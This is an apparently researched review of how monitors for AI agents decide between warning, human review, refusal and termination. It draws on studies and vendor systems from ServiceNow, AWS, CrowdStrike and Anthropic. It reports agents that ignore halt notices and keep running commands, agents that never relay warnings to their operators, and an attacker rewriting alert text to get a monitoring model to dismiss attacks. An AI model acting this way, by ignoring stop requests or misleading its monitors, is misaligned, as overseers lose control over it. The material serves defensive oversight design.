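In an invented example, 40 of 100 runs would fail if left alone. A detector with 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate stops 28 of them, along with 3 runs that would have succeeded. Without restarts, the number of successes falls from 60 to 57. If the operator restarts all 31 stopped runs and the 3 good ones each have an 80% chance of success, they add back 2.4 successes on average. If 20% of the restarted failing runs also succeed, the total rises to 65. If the alarms fall mainly on hard tasks and only 5% of those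 restarts succeed, the total is about 61, with the same 31 extra attempts.

The published results look more like the second case. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. But Shi and Assunção note that a plain restart triggered by its predictor raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

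### When an accurate detector makes the agent worse

The alternative to stopping a run is to correct it and let it continue, but this can also spoil good runs. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a detector that intervened. They call a failure that becomes a success a *recovery*, and a success that becomes a failure a *disruption*. If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failures recovered and $d$ the share of successes disrupted, then

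$$\Delta\text{Success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The intervention raises the success rate only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Without a restart, $r = 0$ and the right-hand side is 1, so termination can never raise the success rate. It can be justified only by the budget it saves or the harm it prevents.

The detector was a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.94, although the 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback) or let the action stand and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. Vasudev and colleagues tested four settings: each response with and without recalibrating the detector's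 probabilities.

| Test and agent | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, range over four settings |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 9–15% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23–31% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12–17% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 7–9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 15% | 13–16% |
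| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 15–17% |

No setting beat the baseline on HotPotQA or GAIA. Vasudev and colleagues call only one gain statistically significant, a 2.8-point improvement (p = 0.014) on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed anyway. If that p-value is uncorrected, like those in their tables, correcting for the four settings raises it to 0.056.

Without intervention, Qwen answered 58 of 100 HotPotQA questions correctly. The intervention recovered 7 of the 42 failures ($r$ = 17%) but disrupted 11 of the 58 successes ($d$ = 19%), a net loss of four correct answers. At those rates, the intervention would help only if Qwen's failure rate without it exceeded 53%, and it was 42%.

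The disruptions happened early, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly at once. For example, the agent had the correct answer when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the detector intervened at the first step. The agent then started searching, the search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that produced no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

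A better detector would not have helped much. Qwen's success rate was 51% with the detector and 49% with equally frequent random interventions. On HotPotQA, a detector that intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but that requires a second full run and a perfect judge.

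The size of the disruption effect for each agent is less certain. The appendix gives 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax, but its table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. For Qwen, the same table lists more recoveries than disruptions, which would mean a gain, but every setting showed a loss on those tests. The success rates in the table above are more reliable than these breakdowns.

### The pilot before deployment

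Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$, and deploying it only if $p$ exceeds the break-even value by a safety margin. In their 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, the agent failed 89% of the time ($p$), $r$ was about 12% and $d$ was about 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even value of 82%, which implied that the intervention would improve results, and it did in the full test on 202 tasks.

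If all three rates come from the same pilot, the condition holds exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, that is, when the success rate went up. Splitting the change into $r$ and $d$ is useful when the failure rate in service will differ from the pilot's, but only if $r$ and $d$ stay the same.

A small pilot also estimates $d$ poorly when successes are rare. The published percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 50 tasks and 16 successes, 9 of them disrupted. The 95% interval for $d$ would then be about 30% to 80%, even if the attempts were independent. A pilot of this size also can't detect moderate harm. If disruptions and recoveries were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 disruptions to 7 recoveries would still occur about half the time. The pilot's main value is that it could detect a collapse like MiniMax's.

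Some apparent recoveries and disruptions are also due to chance, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next without any intervention. Running the agent twice without the detector during the pilot would show how many of these chance differences to expect.

### One message to a wandering agent

Interrupting the agent with a message is milder than stopping the run. In *Modality Matters*, such a message raised the number of wandering runs in which the agent declared the task finished from 6 to 14 out of 20 (p = 0.021). This p-value is consistent with nine runs in which the agent declared the task finished only with the message and one in which it did so only without it.

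A neutral message worked as well as one asking for a new plan (p = 1.0), so the interruption seems to matter more than the advice. However, a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Changing the model's activations at layer 11 had no detectable effect (p = 0.63).

An agent can declare a task finished without solving it, but the benchmark's tests indicated that the rescued patches were real fixes. The share of solved tasks rose from about 23% to 50%, though this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). The two rates also came from different sessions, so something other than the message may have contributed.

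These results weaken the case for a tier that terminates wandering runs. The termination pair in *Tool-Entropy Collapse* caught 14 of the 20. If those 14 responded like the whole group, about 10 would finish if sent a message, about 4 if left alone, and none if terminated. Yet all 14 stops count as correct in the tier's 70% recall. It would be better to send a message first and terminate only if the agent is still repeating itself some steps later. This uses extra steps on the runs that the message does not rescue.

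Vicentino interrupted only wandering runs, so the experiment does not show how the message affects a good one. The warnings in Vasudev and colleagues' study lowered success on HotPotQA by up to 29 points. Those warnings often came at the first step and told the agent that its action might lead to failure, so a neutral message late in a run may do less damage. An operator would have to test this on successful runs that trigger the alarm.

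An operator with access to the model's activations can also copy late-layer activations from a successful run into a wandering one, though sending a message is much easier. In *The Lever Is Late*, the copied activations made the agent call the finish tool at 5 of 12 decision points, compared with none without them (one-sided p = 0.031). This worked only when the successful run came from a matching task.

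### Diagnosis and repair

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failed run and guides the next attempt. The system links each of the agent's decisions to later ones that depend on it, looks for unusual parts of the resulting graph, and uses a language model to identify the root cause. The next attempt starts with short instructions for avoiding the error. A second component can watch that attempt and add reminders when the agent repeats itself or ignores the instructions.

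They tested it on 123 simulated customer-service tasks that an agent using Qwen3.7-max had failed, and allowed up to three further attempts at each. The last column includes all further attempts.

| Response | Tasks repaired | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without guidance | 53 (43%) | 1.38 million |
| Diagnosis before each retry | 74 (60%) | 1.15 million |
| Diagnosis, with reminders during the retry | 85 (69%) | 1.20 million |

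Retrying alone repaired 43% of the failures, so stopping those runs without a restart would have lost many successes. Diagnosis helped most in banking, where retries alone repaired 22 of 83 tasks and the full system repaired 49. The reminders helped because agents stopped following some of their instructions. After 13 tool calls, about half of the retried runs had broken at least one.

But the reminders also did harm. With them, agents completed 16 tasks that they had failed with diagnosis alone, and failed 5 that they had completed. In the three banking tasks among those 5, agents received an average of 29 reminders per task, compared with 11 in the 13 banking tasks that were gained, and tended to make new plans instead of carrying out the required action. By Vasudev and colleagues' measures, $r$ was 16 out of 49 (33%) and $d$ was 5 out of 74 (7%), a much better ratio of $r$ to $d$ than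 in their own tests. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues tested only tasks that the benchmark had already marked as failed, so their results do not show how much harm a false positive would do. In production, a detector would have to decide which runs had failed. Repairing a good run would mean paying for at least one more attempt, and the agent might, for example, deposit the same cheque twice. Dubey's repair system avoided this problem by acting only on exact checks, which raised no false alarms.

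### A companion that interrupts quietly

*The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested a monitor that adds guidance to the agent's context while it works. One version asks the same language model every two steps whether the agent is looping, drifting or stuck, which adds about 11% to the running time. The other uses a probe on the model's activations and had no measurable overhead.

On one task, the liar paradox, the first version reduced repeated wording by 52% to 62% in two sessions. In a test with six reasoning tasks, it did not reduce repetition on average, and having no companion worked best on three of them. The probe did better on average, with a quality gain of 0.47 standard deviations, but the spread between tasks was almost twice the size of that gain.

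These results are weak evidence for using a companion in production. Each condition had only three runs per task, the model graded its own answers, and Khan and Khan ran no significance tests. The best probe was trained on 35 examples that the other companion had labelled. Khan and Khan recommend companions for tasks that tend to cause loops, citing an average gain of 0.37 for the first version. But their results for the two tasks in that group were +0.71 and −0.82, which average to −0.06.

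The test measured the effect on whole tasks and did not separate correct alarms from false ones. A needless message uses few tokens, but with the first version, quality fell by 0.82 standard deviations on two of the six tasks. With three runs each, that drop could be due to chance.

### What a false positive costs under each response

A pause preserves the run while a person or another program decides what to do. It requires saved state that the agent can resume from, which many systems lack. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that current designs force a user who interrupts an agent to discard all its progress. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a pause can end with a modified action, and a deferred decision can trigger a rollback if it times out, so a false alarm that nobody answers can undo good work.

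The table compares the cost of each response when the run was going to succeed.

| Response | Direct cost | Risk to the good run |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | One extra message and the agent's reply | Unknown, since Vicentino tested only wandering runs |
| Warning or rollback during the run | One or more repeated steps | In Vasudev and colleagues' HotPotQA tests, about one success in five lost with Qwen in one setting, and at least two in five with MiniMax |
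| Diagnosis and repair | At least one more full attempt | The new attempt may fail or repeat an outside action |
| Pause with saved state | Waiting time and a reviewer's attention | Low if the state is still valid when the run resumes |
| Termination | All work so far, plus any clean-up | Certain loss without a restart; with one, a second full cost and the chance that it fails |

The Qwen and MiniMax figures come from runs in which the detector often intervened several times, so a single false alarm may cost less.

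Lost work matters less when the agent is about to do harm. A message or a diagnosis after the run comes too late to stop it from deleting backups, and a rollback may have nothing to restore. Pausing the agent before the command runs would prevent the damage, and a false alarm would only delay the run.

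## When should a detector alert a person, and when should it act alone?

After an alarm, an operator can let the run continue, ask a person to review it, or stop it at once. The best choice depends on how likely the run is to be bad and on the losses each response could cause. Comparing these losses gives a range of probabilities in which review is worthwhile, though for some kinds of failure no such range exists.

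### Comparing the three costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the run is bad, given the detector's score. Let $H$ be the harm from letting a bad run continue, $L$ the loss from stopping a good one, and $c$ the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviews are instant and always correct. The expected costs are then:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue | $pH$ |
| Stop | $(1-p)L$ |
| Review | $c$ |

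Review costs less than continuing when $p > c/H$, and less than stopping when $p < 1 - c/L$. It is therefore the best choice when

$$\frac{c}{H} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With baseline costs of $H = 100$, $L = 40$ and $c = 5$, in dollars or any other unit, the operator should let a run continue if the probability that it is bad is below 5%, stop it if the probability is above 87.5%, and have a person review it in between. At 50%, continuing costs 50 on average, stopping costs 20 and review costs 5.

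If $H$ falls to 4 and the other costs stay the same, review never pays, because it costs more than the harm it could prevent. The operator then has to choose between continuing and stopping, and stopping is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+H} = \frac{40}{44} \approx 91\%.$$

No probability makes review worthwhile unless $c$ is less than $HL/(H+L)$. This limit is about 29 at the baseline values of $H$ and $L$, and 3.6 when $H$ is 4.

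C. K. Chow derived the same kind of rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). When the classification of an item is too uncertain, a machine can reject the item and leave the decision to someone else, which is called the reject option. Chow's rule for two classes is the special case in which both kinds of error are equally bad. If $H$ and $L$ both equal 1, the machine should reject an item when $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$.

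A wasteful loop resembles the case where $H$ is 4. The tokens saved by stopping it may be worth less than an engineer's time, and stopping a good run loses its result. Vicentino's termination pair flagged 14 wandering runs and 2 successful ones. At these costs, stopping all 16 would save at most 56 and lose 80. The pair would break even only if it also flagged at least six of the other 39 failed runs, early enough to save the tokens.

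Suppose an agent is about to delete a production database, the harm would be 1,000, and no reviewer could respond in time. With $L$ still at 40, stopping has the lower expected loss whenever $p$ exceeds $40/1{,}040$, or about 4%, so an operator could reasonably act on an alarm that is wrong 19 times out of 20.

Refusing a single action instead of ending the run also lowers the threshold, because it reduces $L$. If a mistaken refusal causes a loss of 4 and the harm is 100, refusing is better than allowing the action when the probability of harm is above 4%, and a review that causes a loss of 5 is never worthwhile. This assumes the agent can continue without the refused action.

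### Slow and mistaken reviewers

When review is instant and accurate, the upper limit $1 - c/L$ does not depend on $H$. Severe harm alone is therefore not a reason to bypass the reviewer, who would prevent all of it. The argument for acting automatically depends on how much harm happens before the reviewer decides.

If the run continues during the review and a share $\delta$ of the harm happens in the meantime, review costs $c + p\,\delta H$ on average. It is then the best choice when

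$$\frac{c}{(1-\delta)H} < p < \frac{L-c}{L+\delta H}.$$

If half the harm happens before the decision, the range in which review is the best option shrinks from 5–87.5% to 10–39% at the baseline costs. If more than 82.5% of the harm happens before the decision, review is never the best option.

Pausing the run during the review removes most of this problem, provided the pause begins before the harmful action. The pause stops the harm but delays good runs. If that delay counts as a loss of 2, review is best between 7% and 87%, almost the same range as with an instant reviewer.

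Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they miss a share $m$ of bad runs and wrongly stop a share $f$ of good ones. Review then costs $c + p\,mH + (1-p)fL$, and is best when

$$\frac{c+fL}{(1-m)H+fL} < p < \frac{(1-f)L-c}{(1-f)L+mH}.$$

With $m$ at 20% and $f$ at 10%, the range is 11–55%. Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring a system with too many false alarms, which would raise $m$. If reviewers miss 80% of bad runs but never stop a good one, the range narrows to 25–29%. The table gives the ranges for all these cases, using the baseline costs unless noted otherwise.

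| Situation | Continue | Review | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, accurate review | below 5% | 5–87.5% | above 87.5% |
| Half the harm comes before the decision | below 10% | 10–39% | above 39% |
| Run pauses during review, delay costs 2 | below 7% | 7–87% | above 87% |
| Reviewers miss 20% of bad runs and stop 10% of good ones | below 11% | 11–55% | above 55% |
| Reviewers miss 80% of bad runs | below 25% | 25–29% | above 29% |
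| Wasteful loop, $H = 4$ | below 91% | never | above 91% |
| Harm of 1,000, too fast for review | below 4% | never | above 4% |

### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, but a detector's score often isn't one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models that sort security alerts in a simulated company. It evaluated their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18, while stating 50% every time would score 0.25. The small models Canale fine-tuned stated 90% confidence in every answer because every training example contained that figure.

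An operator can instead estimate $p$ from past alarms, as the share that were correct among runs with similar scores. That share is a precision, so it falls as bad runs become rarer. At the baseline costs, alarms that are correct 71% or 19% of the time justify a review on average, and alarms that are correct 2% of the time justify no response. None of these rates exceeds the 87.5% needed for automatic stopping, although the rate among the highest-scoring runs might.

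### Tiers of response and tiers of scrutiny

The tiers in Vicentino's proposal are responses: log, alert or stop. In other systems described as tiered, the tiers are levels of scrutiny, with a lightweight check on every action and slower checks that use more compute for unclear cases. An action can go through every level of scrutiny and still be allowed to proceed.

Two designs illustrate tiers of scrutiny. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system in which the language model can only propose actions, and a separate process checks and executes them. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for existing coding agents that checks actions before they run. The gateway also examines each *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can install, before the agent first uses it.

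| Check | Parallax | ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Allow, deny or escalate by type of action and file path | Rules and a risk score, with no model call |
| Classifier | 37 rules for dangerous patterns and a small trained model, either of which can block | None |
| Language model | A separate model, limited by default to 100 calls a day | One model call with 25 attack patterns, then a longer investigation if needed |
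| Person | Approves or denies the action | Decides on "defer" verdicts if someone is available |

In Parallax, the trained classifier blocks an action if it is at least 85% confident that the action is an attack. If it flags an action with less confidence, the language model decides whether to block it. That model receives the proposed action but not the agent's conversation, so a misleading conversation cannot influence it directly. If any check crashes or times out, the system blocks the action. The system also saves a copy of a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it, which reduces the harm if all the checks miss an attack.

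Fokou tested Parallax by sending harmful tool calls directly to the checking process, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. In 280 adversarial test cases, the default configuration blocked 98.9% of attacks with no false positives, and the strictest one blocked all of them. The strength of the false-positive result depends on how many harmless actions the test included. Zero false positives in 50 harmless actions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and zero in 1,000 with up to 0.4%. These rates are per action, and a run can contain hundreds of actions, so the chance of a false positive during a run could be much higher.

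Wang and colleagues counted the events that reached each of ClawSentry's checks in 300 runs (60 attack cases with each of five reviewing models). The fixed rules examined 8,310 events. Of these, 1,036 (12%) went to a language model for a single judgement, and 114 (1.4%) received the longer investigation. These counts exclude 689 reviews of newly installed skills. All 60 cases contained an attack, so the proportion of events that need a model may be different in ordinary work.

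This design saves resources by using fewer of them on easy cases, but the certainty required before a check blocks an action still depends on $H$, $L$ and $c$. A single system can have tiers of both kinds.

### When nobody answers

A plan that relies on human review also needs a rule for alerts that nobody answers. By default, Parallax denies the action if nobody responds within 300 seconds. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without a human reviewer and treated every "defer" verdict as a block.

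At the baseline costs, denial is a poor default if it ends the run. Without a reviewer, stopping has a lower average cost than continuing only when $p$ exceeds $40/140$, or 29%. The operator sends every run above 5% for review, so denying by default would also stop runs between 5% and 29%, which are better left to continue. For a run with a 10% chance of being bad, stopping costs 36 on average and continuing costs 10. If denial blocks only a single action, and a mistaken block costs 4, the average cost of denying falls to 3.6 and denial becomes the right default.

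An attacker may also choose a time when nobody is watching, which would raise $p$ for unanswered alerts. Fokou assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, which makes denial easier to justify.

ClawSentry blocked every unanswered request, which may have kept agents from completing some tasks. In a test of 60 tasks with malicious skills, agents completed 19 tasks without the gateway and 15 with it. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to excessive blocking and expect that a human reviewer would recover some of the lost tasks. A difference of four tasks could also be due to chance.

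### Automatic containment of security incidents

Canale compared human review with automatic action in a simulated company of 200 employees, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The responses isolated people's accounts, machines and services instead of stopping AI agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about termination detectors. A language model first judged each alert. Under one policy, a simulated person then reviewed every alert, with a delay that reflected working hours. Under the other, software isolated the suspect as soon as the model called an alert malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alerts the model judged benign, and sent the rest to a person.

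| | Human review of every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | 0 | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster at the median, but the two medians cover different sets of attacks. If the 17 cases were the most obvious ones, a person might also have handled them faster than average.

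The automatic policy contained 15 fewer attacks, probably because it closed alerts. In another experiment, the model sorted alerts from the same simulated run and left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. Software that isolated suspects automatically but left all other alerts to people might have kept the gain in speed without losing those cases. Canale did not test that combination.

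At the baseline costs, the missed attacks cost more than the automatic policy saves in reviews. Over a day and a half, fifteen missed attacks would cost 1,500, while the policy saved about 105 reviews, worth 525. Wrongful actions reduce that saving further. The savings could exceed the losses if each missed attack cost less, but any attack serious enough to justify isolating an engineer's account is likely to be expensive.

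Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced the share of wrongful actions only from 12.5% to about 9%. At 95%, the software took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. The small improvement fits the poor calibration of the model's stated confidence.

The wrongful share would be much higher if attacks were rarer. The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. With one-hundredth as many attacks and the same harmless activity, the software would still take about two wrongful actions a day but only one correct action a week, so about 93% of its actions would be wrongful.

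### Closing an alert without a person

Closing an alert also counts as acting alone, because the suspicious activity then continues without review. At the baseline costs, an operator should close an alert only if the probability of an attack is below 5%.

Canale trained a small model with a reward that implied a much higher limit. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 point for closing a real attack. It earned 0 points for sending a false alarm to review and 0.5 for sending a real attack. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is a real attack, the average reward is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$ for closing the alert and $0.5p$ for sending it to review. Closing therefore earns a higher average reward than review whenever $p$ is below 40%.

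After this training, the model closed more real attacks. Before it, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen in training. In six further training runs from the same starting point, that share rose to between 43% and 86%. Two of the six used a penalty five times as large for closing an attack, which lowers the break-even probability to 15%. Compared with otherwise identical runs, the share fell from 57% to 43% in one case and rose from 68% to 70% in the other. Canale therefore treats the reward as only a possible explanation. It makes sense for operators to measure which alerts a model closes, because the penalties chosen for its training do not reliably set the threshold it uses.

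Fixed limits on which alerts the model could close worked better. In the best design, alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to a person, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. Across three simulated companies, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached a person regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 still reached a person, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulated companies, four attacks never reached a person because the model closed their alerts, so the limits reduced the risk but did not remove it.

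A model that reads text written by the suspect can also be manipulated. Canale let a simulated attacker rewrite text that appeared in the alert and see the model's verdict after each attempt. Without any manipulation, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 attack cases. The attacker got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts, or 30% with the limits on confidence and risk score in place. An agent's explanations of its actions can mislead a monitor in a similar way, so an estimate of $p$ from ordinary runs may be too low for runs under attack.

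### Warning the agent or refusing the action

A warning to the agent takes less effort than a human review and is less disruptive than a refusal. Wang and colleagues compared three responses to a suspicious skill, using the coding agent Claude Code with the language model MiniMax-M3. The gateway could refuse to run the skill, add a warning to its documentation, or allow its use but send the agent a safety message during the run that appeared to come from the user. The percentages below exclude runs with technical faults.

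| Response | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 of 59 (8.5%) | 11 of 59 (18.6%) |
| Message during the run | 6 of 57 (10.5%) | 10 of 57 (17.5%) |
| Warning in the documentation | 14 of 57 (24.6%) | 12 of 57 (21.1%) |

Refusal prevented more attacks than a warning in the documentation, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02, Fisher's exact test). But refusal and a message during the run differed by only one successful attack, so these counts do not show that refusal is better than the message. Wang and colleagues make the plausible argument that refusal is structurally stronger, because a warning reaches an agent that may already have read the attacker's instructions.

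Every skill in this comparison was malicious, so the comparison does not measure the harm of refusing clean ones. In a separate test, one reviewing model flagged all 48 malicious skills and 4 of 53 clean ones (7.5%). If one skill in a thousand were malicious, only 1.3% of refusals at those rates would be correct. Refusing skills without human review would then be worthwhile only if a malicious skill did at least 75 times as much harm as refusing a clean one. A skill that steals credentials could well meet that threshold, especially if the user can replace a refused skill with another.

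### Notices that agents do not pass on

An advisory alert must reach a person, and the agent can't be relied on to pass it on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested notices that a server shows to any agent that connects to it. Five language models were given simple administrative tasks on a remote server. One kind of notice, "warn", was advisory and let the agent continue. In 100 trials, no agent mentioned this notice to its operator, so the true reporting rate is probably below 4%.

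Agents were more likely to respond to a notice telling them to withdraw before they began. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o withdrew in 55% to 75% of cases. The fifth model, Llama 3.3, mostly did not respond. An instruction from the operator could also override the notice. In a smaller test, GPT-4o continued in four of five trials when its prompt stated that the server's owner had authorised the check.

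Requests to stop were less effective once the agent was working. Munirathinam sent a halt notice to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after their first or second command. The agents never acknowledged the notice in the 20 trials where it appeared in a command's output, but always did in the 20 where it appeared as a message in the conversation. They did not stop in any of the 40 trials, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same set-up, so the result depends on the model. All the models in these tests are older, and newer ones may respond differently.

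The neutral message in *Modality Matters* helped wandering agents declare their work finished, so sending one like it is a reasonable first response to a wasteful loop. But given the results above, an operator who needs a run to stop cannot rely on the agent to comply with a message.

The harness can enforce the stop instead. Munirathinam added a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as a halt notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while agents that had to comply voluntarily stopped in 23% of runs on the same task. The program only searches for a fixed string, so the result shows that the harness can carry out a stop reliably but doesn't measure how well a detector decides when to send one.

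## How do companies divide alerts from automatic stops?

Companies are fairly willing to let software refuse single actions, but most are slower to let it end a run or shut down an agent. Usually a warning or refusal comes first, and a stop follows only after repeated alarms or on a person's order. Anthropic and OpenAI publish error rates for programs that review single actions, but published rates for systems that stop whole runs are much harder to find.

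### Three days of warnings at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that businesses use to manage records such as IT incidents, and a trigger in it can start an agent whenever a record meets a set condition. If the condition is badly written, the trigger can start the agent on the same record repeatedly, and the customer pays for each conversation.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a daily scheduled job that checks for this fault by counting how often each trigger has fired. By default, a day counts as a breach if the trigger fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records. The job emails the creators of the trigger and of any linked agents on the first day of a breach, and again on the second and third days if the breach continues.

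On the third day, the software disables the trigger in "enforce" mode but leaves it running in "warn only" mode, the default. ServiceNow lists the same three emails for both modes and describes the trigger as inactive in the subject line of the third, so a customer in the default mode should check whether it is. Re-enabling a disabled trigger restarts the count from the first day.

A trigger has started at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 conversations by the time the software disables it. A trigger that fires 100 times a day on each of 24 records starts 2,400 conversations a day but would never count as a breach. The slow pace still makes sense for a fault that only wastes money. A legitimate trigger could also breach the limits, for instance by running at every update to a busy set of tickets, and its owner gets two warnings before the software disables it. ServiceNow gives no error rate. Disabling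 a trigger prevents new runs but doesn't end those already under way, so it doesn't protect against an agent that does its damage in one run.

### Classes of action and automatic isolation at AWS

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that customers who build agents sort actions by impact and reversibility before any alarm occurs. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone. It also takes medium-risk actions without waiting for approval, but the operator gets a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

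This sorting doesn't depend on a detector. Deleting a database needs approval even if the run looks normal, so a detector's misses don't matter for that action. The drawback is that people must review every such action, including the legitimate ones.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* lets a detector trigger an agent's isolation without waiting for a person. The customer measures each agent's normal behaviour, such as how many emails a support agent sends or how many commands a coding agent runs. When a departure from normal exceeds a severity threshold, software isolates the agent. It first saves the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations for investigators. It then denies all permissions to the agent's identity, because an agent could restart with the same permissions if only its process were stopped. It also tells dependent systems to switch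 to a fallback.

A person can restore the agent, but AWS recommends that several people authorise this, so a mistaken isolation takes longer to reverse than to impose. Under the cost rule, this delay increases the loss from stopping a good run and justifies a higher threshold. AWS gives no threshold value or error rate, but it warns that generic thresholds produce false alarms or missed detections. This happened when Dubey applied a monitor fitted to one model to a different model.

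### Switches for people and switches for scores

The security company CrowdStrike introduced a kill switch in November 2026 that only an authorised administrator can trigger. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, the switch stops the agent at a network gateway, prevents it from relaunching on chosen machines and bars it from the company's network. CrowdStrike plans to make the switch work on the machine itself as well. An audit trail records every action. A CrowdStrike representative had earlier told SiliconANGLE that the company did not have a kill switch in the form customers might expect.

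A competing product from Trust3 AI lets people stop an agent manually, and can also stop it automatically when its security score falls below a set threshold. TechRadar doesn't report the threshold or an error rate. With CrowdStrike's switch, a false alarm wastes an administrator's time but stops an agent only if the administrator is also mistaken. The drawback is that the agent may keep working until someone responds.

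According to the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point, another security vendor, argues that the choice should depend on why the agent is misbehaving. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, software should stop it at once, because people cannot react fast enough. Check Point considers it much more common for an overzealous agent to use a forbidden tool or delete files to get its task done. For that case it recommends "steering", which means checking each planned action against the original task, blocking dangerous ones and offering the agent a safe alternative. It also warns that users will find ways around security tools that interrupt work too readily.

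Check Point sells steering, which offers an agent a safe alternative to a blocked action, and its evidence comes from its own research experiment rather than a test of a commercial product. Steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without protection. These results support steering, but they do not show that software can distinguish a hijacked agent from an overzealous one at the time of an alert. Either might try to send a password file to an outside server. If a detector cannot identify the cause, the operator has to choose a response based on the action and its likely harm.

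### Anthropic refuses the action and lets the run continue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggests that many paid little attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that decides for them. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A language model classifier checks every other action before it runs.

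The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Otherwise the agent might persuade it that a dangerous command was safe, or a malicious web page might mislead it. AWS, by contrast, recommends including the agent's reasoning in the request sent to a human reviewer, so the agent might persuade the reviewer in the same way.

Checking happens in two steps. A fast check gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic reports these error rates:

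| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The system blocks an action only if both steps flag it, which is the reverse of Vicentino's pairs. Adding the second step can therefore lower both the false-positive rate and recall but can't raise either. Anthropic gave up about 10 percentage points of recall on real cases to remove 95% of the false alarms.

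The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from 9 misses in only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

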